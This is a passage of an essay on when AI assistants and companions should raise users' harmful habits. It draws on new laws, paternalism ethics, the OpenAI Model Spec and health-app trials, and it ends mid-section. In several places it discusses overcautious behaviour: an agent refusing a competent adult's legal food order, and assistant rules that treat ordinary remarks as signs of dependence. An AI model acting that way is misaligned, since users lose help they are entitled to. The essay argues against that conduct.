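New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which must include referring the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The required reminder does not include a suggestion to take a break.

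California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it too requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the companion must by default suggest a break and repeat that it is not human at least every three hours during continued use. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will not measure how many people in need of a referral the companion missed, or whether the referrals helped anyone.

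Neither three-hour rule would affect Ana, who asks about her partner for ten minutes a night. New York's law defines a companion partly by its ability to remember earlier sessions, but the reminder it requires depends on the length of the current session. A company could comply without comparing a user's sessions from one month to the next.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 that came closer to a duty to judge the trajectory than the final rules, which took effect in 2026. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. But it did not define a level of dependence at which a provider had to act. A provider could count hours, which would miss Ana, or try to judge whether the companion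 had replaced her friends, which would require much more private information.

These laws are too new for there to be good evidence on whether they reduce harm. Experience with voluntary reminders in other products is discouraging. Fewer than 1% of the British gambling accounts used pop-ups that showed how long a session had lasted. Compulsory reminders will reach more people, though users may learn to dismiss them.

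### What an assistant could borrow

The broker's rule shows that a duty to judge a series of transactions can work without an exact limit. FINRA starts from a rough number and then considers what the customer wanted and could afford. A household agent could do the same, starting from a target Ben had set himself, such as three late suppers a week.

An assistant could adopt the duty to evaluate that applies in gambling. After raising Ben's orders with him, it would check whether he ordered less and slept better, and whether he had moved to another app. The Norwegian trial also suggests it is worth telling people a total they may have underestimated.

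The analogy is weaker outside a person's finances. A broker can see every trade in the account and measure the cost in dollars, and regulators can use decades of cases to judge how much trading is excessive. Reassurance has no equivalent of a turnover rate, and there is no agreed number of errands that Carl should keep for himself. His agent may be able to detect that he has stopped doing his own shopping but not that he has joined an exercise class. More complete evidence would require monitoring much more of his life, whereas the British regulator does not let a gambling company see even four facts about a customer's debts until the customer has spent heavily.

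The strongest measures, such as closing an account, would also work badly for AI assistants. When a gambling operator closes an account, the customer loses a pastime. If Carl's agent stopped ordering his food because he had become too dependent on it, he might go hungry, and if Ana's companion closed her account, she might lose the only one she talks to at night. An assistant therefore has more reason than a gambling operator to keep helping after it has raised a concern.

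## Whether an assistant should raise what it sees

The law requires a gambling operator to act on signs of harm, but no such rule applies to Ben's agent once it has detected the rise in his late orders. It could fill the next order without comment, mention the rise and then fill the order, or refuse. Refusing a legal order from a competent adult is hard to defend, so the harder question is whether the agent should mention the rise.

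### An argument for speaking

The case for mentioning it rests on four premises:

1. The assistant has evidence about the pattern that the user lacks.
2. On reflection, the user would want to hear it.
3. Hearing it leaves the choice with the user.
4. An assistant that stays silent and continues to help contributes to the harm.

If all four are true, a remark would be useful to Ben without limiting his freedom, and the agent would still be involved if it said nothing.

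The agent probably does have evidence that Ben lacks, at least about quantities. He remembers last night's curry, but he may not know that he ordered three times a week in winter and now orders six. But Ben knows whether his shifts have changed, whether he enjoys the food and whether he is already worried, and the agent doesn't. Ana knows that she asks the same question every night, so she would learn little from a count, and Carl knows better than his agent whether he still goes for walks. People may also carry on as before even when they are informed. The people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment foresaw how their habits would develop and hardly adjusted.

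To judge whether Ben would want to hear about the rise, the assistant has to predict his reflective endorsement, meaning what he would approve of after thinking calmly with the relevant facts. The evidence from phones is mixed. Most adults in the experiment accepted limits that constrained them, but hardly any teenagers used the optional tools on real platforms. The answer probably also depends on the subject, since Ben might welcome a remark about his spending and resent one about his weight. The callers in the Norwegian gambling trial avoided guessing by asking customers whether they wanted to hear their losses. An assistant that serves someone for months can ask in advance too, though a general yes in January may not cover a remark about the user's marriage in June.

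A remark leaves Ben's options open, but it can still influence him. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three in four people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice after one conversation. Ben's agent also controls the ordering, so he may take a mild observation as a hint that it will stop ordering.

The claim that silence contributes to the harm varies most in strength between the three users. Ana's companion writes the reassurance itself. Carl's agent directly causes the loss, because its help replaces his walk to the shop. Ben could order the curry by telephone, so his agent makes a smaller difference, unless it suggested the meal. Even an assistant that contributes to the harm may have no duty to speak. Few people think that a cashier who sells cigarettes must warn each smoker about the health risks. But unlike a long-term assistant, the cashier doesn't know how many packets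 a customer bought last winter and hasn't offered to look after the customer's affairs.

The argument is therefore strongest when the assistant has encouraged the habit and knows a total that the user has asked to be told. It is weak for Ana's question, where the companion contributes a great deal but can tell her little that she doesn't already know.

### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Any such remark risks paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, or substituting one's judgement for theirs, for their own good. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement against it, but Cholbi (2016) notes that some of Mill's remarks rule out compulsion and control while permitting people to reason with, persuade or plead with someone. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back,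 because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Ben's suppers are at most a risk, so Mill would allow the agent to mention them but not to withhold them.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg later separated two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides fully voluntary choices. Tsai recalls in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that Feinberg's conditions that make a choice less voluntary included strong passions and gripping moods such as depression, as well as drunkenness and ignorance. Soft paternalism supports telling Ben how often he orders if he has no idea, but it supports nothing further if he hears the figure and still wants the curry.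 Justifying a refusal at that point would require a defense of hard paternalism, such as the one Pope (2002) gives in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving people information is not always respectful. Offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker acts out of distrust in the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that belongs to the other person. Suppose that Ben's agent answers his request with the number of calories he has eaten since Monday. The figure is true and he can ignore it, but he may reasonably take it to mean that he can't manage his own dinner.

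Some philosophers accept Tsai's conclusion but explain it differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. Daniel Groll's work on paternalism helps show why that matters by distinguishing between counting a person's wishes as one consideration among others and treating them as decisive. Suppose Ben has told his agent not to comment on his food. An agent that stays quiet because his meals are his own business accepts that the decision is his. If it stayed quiet because a comment would annoy him, it would only be weighing his annoyance against other considerations, and might speak tomorrow if the balance changed.

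Bondy (2024) also responds to Tsai, arguing that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, interferes with how someone inquires and forms beliefs. On that view, the risk with Ben is that the agent decides what he ought to be thinking about when he only asked for supper.

Silence can be disrespectful too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that people have a moral obligation not to give up on persuading others out of distrust, though other considerations can outweigh it. Galley writes about moral disagreements, but the argument extends to Ben. An agent that says nothing because it predicts he would only make excuses has also judged him incapable of responding to reasons. Since both speaking and staying silent can express distrust, it matters more whether Ben has invited the remark and whether he can end the discussion.

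Who speaks also matters. In a later chapter, Tsai argues that people may do things for a friend's good that would be insulting from a stranger. A question about someone's health may cheer them up if a close friend asks it, but can seem creepy from an acquaintance. Tsai considers the objection that friends simply know more, so a stranger with the same information could interfere just as well, and replies that friendship also involves shared history, shared projects, trust and mutual vulnerability. When the help always goes one way, the person receiving it can feel like less than an equal.

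Ana's companion resembles the well-informed stranger more than the friend. She has confided in it for months, but it has taken no such risk with her, and she can't tell it unwelcome truths about itself in return. But Tsai also notes that people in a relationship work out for themselves what each may say. An assistant and its user can do this without being friends. If Ben has often asked his agent to watch his spending, a remark about takeaways will seem ordinary to him.

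Distance may offer another way to avoid the insult. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) argues that the state has an advantage over individuals when it acts paternalistically because it stands further from the people it affects, and that it doesn't show disrespect when it fails to tailor its measures to detailed information about each person. An assistant could copy this by sending every user the same monthly summary of orders and spending. Since no detector would choose who received it, there would be no false alarms. But the summary would be easy to ignore, and it would suit purchases better than personal worries, since it would be strange to send Ana a monthly count of her doubts about her partner.

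### Who is watching, and for whom

When the agent mentions the rise, Ben also learns that it has been comparing his evenings. He may find that more unpleasant than the suppers, even if he once agreed to a memory feature. Ana might respond by confiding less, or by taking the question to another app. She would lose a place to talk, and her companion would no longer have the evidence it needs to detect whether she is getting worse.

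This discomfort is a better argument against secret monitoring than against speaking up. If the assistant keeps a running total and never mentions it, it monitors Ben just as closely without his knowledge. If he can see the count, correct it or switch it off, he has a say in the monitoring as well as the remark. Some people will switch it off, including some it would have helped.

A company's judgement differs from a friend's because it affects far more people. A friend who thinks eating alone at midnight is sad can trouble a few people with that opinion, while a developer who builds it into an assistant can reach millions in one evening. With the illustrative detector described earlier, an assistant with 100 million users would raise the subject with 4.85 million people who had no problem. Friends also make different mistakes from one another, so a person can get a second opinion, but one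 company's mistakes would all be biased in the same direction.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related worry that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. But a company cannot avoid the problem by keeping its assistants silent, because silence is also one policy applied to everyone. It can reduce the problem by having assistants measure people against their own aims. For example, an assistant can compare Ben's orders with his own wish to order three times a week, without the company deciding when people should eat dinner.

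The company's motives may distort the choice in either direction. A company that earns money from food orders has a reason to keep quiet about them, or to mention them only when it has a meal plan to sell. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to warn too often, since it may be sued over a missed case, while a needless warning does it very little harm. Both companies give too little weight to effects on the user. Ben cannot tell which motive is behind a remark, but he has more reason to trust the remark if it loses the company a sale.

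### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". That wording could support telling Ben his total as well as leaving his dinner alone.

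*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under a new part of the Spec on memory and context, a model should not use or mention context merely because it is available. It should weigh how useful the information would be against the risk that it is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and state its assumption or ask when the matter is unclear or sensitive or a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

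These rules would prevent some bad remarks. Ben's agent should not tell him he is lonely just because he has ordered more food, and it should answer fully and accurately if he asks how it used his history.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a separate passage that is more favourable to speaking up. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or thought more carefully. Someone may later regret an angry email, for instance, or recognise that the harder choice fits their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made. So the agent may ask Ben whether he is happy with six orders a week, but it may not cut them to three just because it expects him to agree later.

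Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in outlook to the old one, and is glad that it discusses the spirit of instructions as well as their letter. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an example of an easy case, since most people have regretted sending one and waiting until morning does little harm. Ben's seventh curry is harder, because he may never regret it and no particular order stands out as the one to stop.

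He also objects that OpenAI removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI classed as guidance on style. This might matter for a remark about someone's habits, since a model that cares how Ben is doing could raise the same fact very differently from one that applies a rule about regret. He is also unhappy that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override.

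An earlier version, from October 2025, was stricter about one kind of cumulative harm (OpenAI, 2025). Under the heading "Respect real-world ties", the assistant had to support the user's connection to the wider world and could not engage in any relationship that undermined a person's capacity or desire for human relationships. OpenAI put this rule at the root level, where neither developers nor users could change it. In one example, a user considers giving up on all their friends. In the approved reply, the assistant accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that talking to nobody may leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel.

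The 2025 rule on real-world ties restricts what the assistant itself may do. A companion could break the rule without noticing any trend, by encouraging a user to rely on it instead of their friends. Ana's companion could also obey the rule in every reply, never disparaging her friends or flirting, while she gradually stopped calling them. The 2026 passage on regret covers any subject and invites the model to speak, but leaves much more to the model's judgement.

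Under the 2025 version's honesty rules, the assistant should also, by default, not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which OpenAI calls lying by omission. It should also explain possible side effects of its advice or actions, especially ones the request does not clearly imply. A doubling of Ben's orders might well qualify. But a developer could override this default with an explicit instruction, so a grocery company that built an agent on the model could have told it not to disclose such totals.

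OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so all of this describes aims.

Anthropic's experience shows how a rule about dependence can go wrong. When the company introduced memory for its assistant Claude in late 2025, it instructed Claude to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to or dependent on it. Claude was to keep a professional distance and watch for listed signs of dependence, including a user saying that talking to Claude helps.

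Mowshowitz criticized these instructions at the time. He argued that many contented users say talking helps, and that people with a serious problem would be less likely to put it that way. He expected the suspicion to make a wide range of conversations worse, including helpful ones. He thought that if Anthropic did need to look for unhealthy attachment, it should use a separate classifier, as it already did for biological risks, and leave ordinary conversations alone. He admitted that he was assuming the problem was rare with the Claude model of that time, and that people inside the company might know better.

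His objection to the listed sign is strong, because many healthy users make the same remark, so most of the alarms will be false. The case for a separate classifier is less complete. A classifier would stop Claude from treating every friendly message as a symptom, but someone would still have to decide what to say to the people it flagged.

### Assistants as fiduciaries

A different approach would govern the company's motives instead of listing what an assistant may say. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational assistants to the standard of a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests because that person depends on their expertise. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have such duties and may not benefit themselves at a client's expense without the client's consent.

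Erickson argues that a company should accept the obligations of an adviser if it designs its product to seem like an attentive one and lets it collect private information about every part of the user's life. The assistant would have to put the user's wellbeing ahead of engagement, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid using private information in ways that harm the user. It could gently challenge an impulse, or mention a helpline to someone who showed clear signs of a gambling problem.

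Under this standard, a household agent could not let its maker's commission keep it quiet about Ben's orders, and it would also have to disclose the commission. Ana's companion could not soothe her every night simply because nightly visits looked good in a report to investors.

Critics can object that an assistant is a tool and, like a hammer, can't be expected to be loyal. Erickson replies that hammers don't give advice on every part of someone's life, and that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. He answers the objection that such a duty is impractical by noting that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage to meet their duties. This is a fair reply about conflicts of interest and privacy, where a company can check what it has disclosed or shared. It is less convincing about a user's best interests over months,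 because a doctor's duty is backed by training, examinations and accepted practice, and nobody has agreed what good practice is for a companion.

A further difficulty is that the company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who may prefer more orders. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this problem in 2019 against an earlier plan to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". Erickson concedes that good advice may reduce engagement and even satisfaction in the short run, and hopes that trust will make up for it later, but a company under pressure to show growth this quarter may not wait.

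The objection from autonomy applies most directly to Ben. An agent required to serve his best interests might refuse to order food that is bad for him. Erickson wants a fiduciary to advise rather than act as a moral authority, and would let it help with risky but legal choices such as vaping. He leaves open exactly where to draw the line and notes that cultures differ on what is in a person's best interest. Some families would see Carl's decision to hand over his errands as a proper part of growing old.

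The duty of loyalty is therefore the more useful half of the proposal, because it removes one bad reason each for staying silent and for speaking. However, a perfectly loyal agent could still nag Ben, and the duty does not determine whether six late suppers a week are bad for him.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule brings the chance of being wrong into the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the user really is on a harmful course, given that the detector has flagged them. The assistant should speak when:

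p × benefit if right > (1 − p) × cost if wrong

Take *p* as 0.33, the share of the detector's flags that were correct in the earlier example. Suppose a gentle question does 6 units of good for someone who needs it and 2 units of harm to someone who doesn't (the units are arbitrary). A refusal might do slightly more good than a question when the assistant is right, but it does far more harm when the assistant is wrong.

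| Response | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | p × benefit | (1 − p) × cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 6 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.34 | Ask |
| Refusal | 8 | 15 | 2.64 | 10.05 | Do not refuse |

Asking can therefore be justified even if the assistant is wrong about most of the people it asks. The rule also gives the minimum probability of being right that justifies each response, which is the loss from a wrong flag divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit from a right one. This minimum is 2/8, or 25%, for the question and 15/23, or about 65%, for the refusal. If harmful courses were rarer and only one flag in seven were right, even the gentle question would not be justified.

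The benefit of 6 assumes that the person acts on the question, and a better detector would not make that more likely. If only one in four people who need the question act on it, the average benefit is 1.5, the left side falls to about 0.5, and the assistant should stay silent.

The positive sum also hides the fact that most people who are asked the question are worse off for it. Among the 725 people flagged in 10,000, 240 gain a total of 1,440 and the other 485 lose a total of 970. Some of those 485 will lose more than others. Ben may soon forget an unnecessary question, whereas Ana may take one as a sign that even her companion thinks something is wrong with her relationship. The harm from a question may also be 2 the first time but much greater the fifth time.

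The rule may also undervalue asking a question. If Ben replies that he now works nights, the agent learns why he orders late and can stop flagging him for it. If the agent refuses the order and he opens another app, it doesn't learn this. Whoever chooses the numbers also largely decides the outcome. A company that profits from orders could justify silence by raising the assumed burden of a question from 2 to 4.

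The rule's most serious fault is that better evidence makes it more likely to override the user. If two independent checks agree and *p* rises to 0.89, the question has an expected net benefit of 5.12 and the refusal 5.47, so the rule favours refusing Ben's supper request. Mill and Groll would reject that result, because being right about Ben's health does not give the agent authority over his meals. The rule is safer if it compares only responses that leave the decision with the user. It can then help the assistant choose between a question, a summary and silence, but it can't favour a refusal, however strong the evidence.

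### What changes the answer

A remark is much easier to justify if Ben has stated a goal. If he told his agent in January that he wanted no more than three late suppers a week, the agent doesn't have to guess how many is too many, and it can see from his receipts that he has passed three. It may still doubt whether he holds the goal, but it can ask him. Without a stated goal, the agent would have to guess whether six orders a week are a problem or simply how he eats.

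If Ben asked earlier to be told, that gives the assistant an even stronger reason to speak up, because it is doing what he asked rather than intruding. But such a request can lapse. A man who asked for reminders during a diet may feel pestered by them a year later, so he needs an easy way to withdraw the request. If he asks for silence, the assistant should respect that equally, at least while the danger is modest.

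The more severe the possible harm, the weaker the evidence an assistant needs before asking. If a question might be worth 30 instead of 6, the rule supports asking when *p* is above about 6%. Repeated remarks about chest pain would justify a question that repeated requests for dessert would not. Erickson would also consider whether a harm is acute or chronic, and whether it affects only the user or other people too. If Ben spends money on suppers that his children need for school shoes, the harm affects them as well.

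An assistant can wait longer when the harm is easier to reverse. Ben can recover from an expensive month, so his agent risks little by watching for a few more weeks to see whether the orders fall. Carl may find it hard to rebuild lost strength, and nobody knows how close he is to being unable to climb the stairs, so his agent has a reason to ask earlier, on weaker evidence. A remark can also be hard to undo, because once Ana knows that her companion has been counting, she can't forget it.

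Age matters because children are still learning to judge their own interests. Tsai sets young children aside because respect for autonomy may carry different weight with them. If a 13-year-old uses a companion until two every morning, the companion has less reason to stay silent than it would with an adult. Old age does not weaken that reason in the same way. Carl is 79, but unless he has trouble understanding his decisions, his agent should raise the matter with him, as it would with Ben. Telling his relatives would need a separate justification.

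Capacity can change within a single evening. Mill made an exception for a person too agitated or absorbed to reflect, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives a modern example. A user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to connect some final dots. In the approved reply, the assistant points out that the user has had very little sleep, suggests rest and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, without looking up flights. The same reply would be odd if the user were a rested tourist.

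Evidence that a person's capacity is impaired has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as sleeplessness, confusion or a sudden change in how the person talks. If Ben hears his total, says that the suppers are worth it and orders another curry, he has only disagreed with his assistant. An assistant that treated his disagreement as proof that he could not decide for himself could dismiss any refusal.

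## How to raise a pattern with the user

Ben's agent can have good reason to mention his late orders and still do it badly. If it tells him at midnight that he now places six a week, up from three last winter, he may feel accused, though he may find the same figures useful on a Sunday afternoon. Counsellors have worked for decades on how to talk to people about drinking and gambling, and designers of health apps have tested when a message changes what people do next.

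### Asking before telling

The staff who telephoned Norway's heaviest gamblers had trained in motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed from work with problem drinkers. With Ben, an agent using this method might start by asking whether it could mention something about his late orders. If he agrees, it gives him the two weekly figures without judging them and asks what he makes of them. If he sounds dissatisfied, it asks what he would like to be different, so that he makes the case for change himself. It then leaves the decision to him, even if he chooses to carry on as before.

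Asking permission lets Ben decline before he has heard anything he might resent. He can check the figures against his receipts. In answering the open question, he may mention something the agent doesn't know, such as a new shift, and the conversation can end there. His reasons are also likely to be better than the agent's guesses. For example, he may care little about his weight but want the money for a holiday.

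Brief intervention is a related but shorter and more direct method for people who came about something else, such as a patient whose doctor asks about alcohol during a check-up. The doctor asks a few standard questions, tells the patient how the answers compare with recommended limits or other people's drinking, gives advice, suggests some ways to cut down and helps set a goal if the patient wants one. The British app Drink Less gives new users similar feedback. Brief interventions are known to reduce harmful drinking, according to *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023). An agent would find it harder to give Ben such feedback, because no health authority publishes a recommended number of takeaways. It would do better to compare his orders with his past orders or his own target.

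Both methods avoid arguing because people who half regret a habit usually have reasons both to keep it and to change it. If the agent argues for fewer suppers, it leaves Ben to argue for more of them. He'll reply that the canteen is shut and that he has earned a hot meal, and saying so may make him believe it more firmly. He may also order the curry to assert his independence. Counsellors who press clients may well meet more resistance, though clients' resistance can also lead counsellors to press.

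### What the counselling evidence can support

The measured effects of motivational interviewing are modest and uncertain. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviewed existing reviews because practitioners used the method widely but it was still unclear who benefits most. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a meta-analysis of help for homeless people, combined three studies of motivational interviewing. Substance use fell by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.01. Results varied so much between studies that a new one might show anything from a fall of 2.07 to a rise of 1.53. Mental health improved by 0.19 standard deviations, but that figure rests on two papers, and the reviewers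 had low confidence in both.

*Psychological interventions for alcohol use disorders in people living with HIV/AIDS* found seven studies that compared motivational interviewing, a form of counselling, with a control group. In one, people who had the counselling drank a third of a standard deviation less per week than the control group after six months. Three others that measured how much people drank found no significant difference.

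Most of these people had far more serious troubles than Ben, so we can't use the figures to predict what one question from a household agent would do. The Norwegian trial is closer to his case, and its calls did reduce gambling. But the researchers compared the calls only with a letter and with no contact, not with calls in which the caller argued. The reduction may therefore be due to the yearly total and not to the way the caller introduced it.

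An assistant has a reason to ask about a pattern rather than lecture, even if asking changes few habits. Many of the people a detector flags will be fine, and a question harms a wrongly suspected user less than a lecture does.

### Prompts on a schedule

Health apps that send advice also have to choose when to send it, several times a day. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* defines a just-in-time adaptive intervention as one that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing state and surroundings. Besides the long-term goal, its designers have to decide four things in advance. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates them with a programme for people giving up smoking, and Ben's agent could decide the same four things.

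| Part | Smoking programme | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point: when the system chooses whether to act | Every two hours while the person is awake | Sunday at 4 p.m. |
| Information used | How stressed the person reports being | Orders in the past four weeks, his own target, and when the agent last raised the subject |
| Decision rule | An if-then statement linking stress to an easy exercise, a harder one or no prompt | If he passed his target in three of the four weeks and the agent has not asked this month, ask |
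| Near-term outcome | Whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour | Whether he makes a plan for the coming week |
| Long-term goal | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | Sleep and spending that he is content with |

The near-term outcome lets the designers learn quickly, but it can mislead them. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone who walks after a prompt may walk less for the rest of the day. Ben might likewise make a plan every Sunday and ignore it by Tuesday.

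HeartSteps is the best-known test of such prompts. Its researchers wanted to get sedentary adults to walk more, and used a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises whether each person gets a prompt. Each of 37 people chose five times of day. At those times, for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion to take a short walk with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stand up and move briefly with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. The app sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving or was already walking, and users could switch the suggestions off for up to eight hours.

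Qian and colleagues explain that the team wanted people to see about two prompts a day, to limit annoyance and habituation (responding less to something as it recurs). In the pilot, people missed about one prompt a day because their phone was in a bag or coat, so the team raised the average number sent to three a day.

At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps to the next half-hour, more than doubling the usual 253. The average gain over all six weeks was only 59 steps, so most of the benefit must have come early. Suggestions to stand up and move had no detectable effect on steps. Together, the two kinds of suggestion added 167 steps at the start and 35 on average, though the average gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

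Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, later examined the same steps minute by minute. People began to respond about ten minutes after a prompt, and the effect had tapered off by about forty minutes. They responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sitting still. The two kinds of suggestion lost their effect at different rates.

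A HeartSteps user could expect up to 126 suggestions over six weeks. An agent that mentioned Ben's suppers once a month would take more than ten years to mention them that many times. So the trial is better evidence against daily nagging than against an occasional remark.

Bell and colleagues randomised 350 users of the Drink Less app every evening at eight for 30 days. A notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour, and that effect didn't change significantly over the month. But the trial was planned for 1,200 users, so it could easily have missed a decline. Opening an app also takes less effort than going for a walk, and it doesn't mean people drank less. People abandoned the app at about the same rate whether they got a daily notification, random ones or none.

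It is doubtful that all this adaptation works better than a simpler app. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which just-in-time programmes outperformed other treatments by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. A newer review, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable. It examined 37 studies but could combine only four trials on daily steps. The average gain was 534 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Only one of these trials compared an adaptive programme with a plain step counter, and its adaptive group walked 202 fewer steps, a difference that could be due to chance.

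Writing the message seems easier than deciding whether and when to send it. Yang and colleagues describe a test with three invented heart patients in which GPT-4's suggestions scored higher than those of health professionals for appropriateness and likely effectiveness. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a current assistant should have no trouble phrasing a kind question for Ben.

### The calmer hour

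Ben's present bias is a reason to ask on Sunday afternoon, when he already wants to order less in the coming week.

Much of the work on just-in-time support tries to reach people when harm is likely. Dowling and colleagues call this a state of vulnerability and distinguish it from a state of receptivity, when the person is able and willing to use help. Their app GamblingLess: In-The-Moment checks three times a day for craving, low confidence and overly positive expectations of gambling. If it finds any of them and the person is free, it offers an exercise. In a pilot study of an earlier version, gambling episodes fell by more than 70% over four weeks. That is encouraging, but the study compared people only with their own starting point, and people often seek help when a habit is at its worst, so some of the drop may have happened without the app.

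A person may be distressed but not ready to seek support. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* suggests that its fixed threshold may have detected moments of distress that people did not see as times to seek support. It adds that a breathing exercise may suit acute distress, while a prompt to contact someone may work better when the person feels ready for it.

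The assistant should therefore discuss the pattern with Ben and Ana when they are calm, and help them decide then what to do about it. At the difficult hour, it should offer only what they asked for when calm. Dowling and colleagues' other app, Gambling Habit Hacker, takes a similar approach. People set their own spending limit, and when a check-in suggests they may break it, the app helps them plan how to keep to it.

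No time of day is calm for everyone. Some users of the Drink Less app asked for reminders in the evening, when people used the app most and perhaps drank most too. Ben's agent can ask him when he would like to talk about patterns it notices.

The assistant should probably also wait until Ben opens the app for some other reason. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers. One is that agents should respond by default and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum, because people tolerate them poorly. The paper cites a study in which more unprompted guidance made people more aware of themselves but also made the guidance seem less useful. A remark about Ben's suppers could easily have both effects.

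Carl's agent can split the question in two. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study of older adults affected by cognitive decline, the program first asked about an activity. If they said no, it asked whether they felt able and willing to do it later that day, and only then made a suggestion, such as a half-hour walk. In the evening it asked whether they had gone. Carl's agent can't see his walks, so it can only find out about them by asking him.

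### Break reminders and trained replies

AI products have mostly used simpler tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) mentions gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Like the reminders that some laws now require, these would not appear during Ana's short nightly visits. They also don't distinguish between a user who is in distress all evening and one who is working on tax returns.

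The same update trained the model to respond differently to signs of emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of people, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, along with 0.03% of messages. That is 1,500 people in every million. It reported these results for the new model:

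| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated replies in real use that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines on reliance | Down about 80% from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 |
| Undesired replies in 507 difficult cases that clinicians judged | 42% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Share meeting the guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 97%, up from 50% |

The improvement looks real, but all three figures measure the model's replies, not whether users saw more of their friends afterwards. The clinicians agreed with one another about 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% means the model follows OpenAI's written guide closely, but many clinicians might still have wanted a different reply. OpenAI also said it would make emotional reliance a standard test for future models, but its 2026 safety summaries leave it out.

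OpenAI gives a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give and not to replace them, and explains what real people can offer. It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A counsellor would like the question but would probably ask it first. As written, the model makes the case for other people before asking why the user prefers AI, and the reason might be a bereavement or a stammer.

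At a rate of 0.15%, false alarms matter even more than they did for Ben. The illustrative detector described earlier would be right about only one in 43 of the people it flagged. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. So what happens to people flagged by mistake deserves as much attention as the detection rate.

### When protection feels like a penalty

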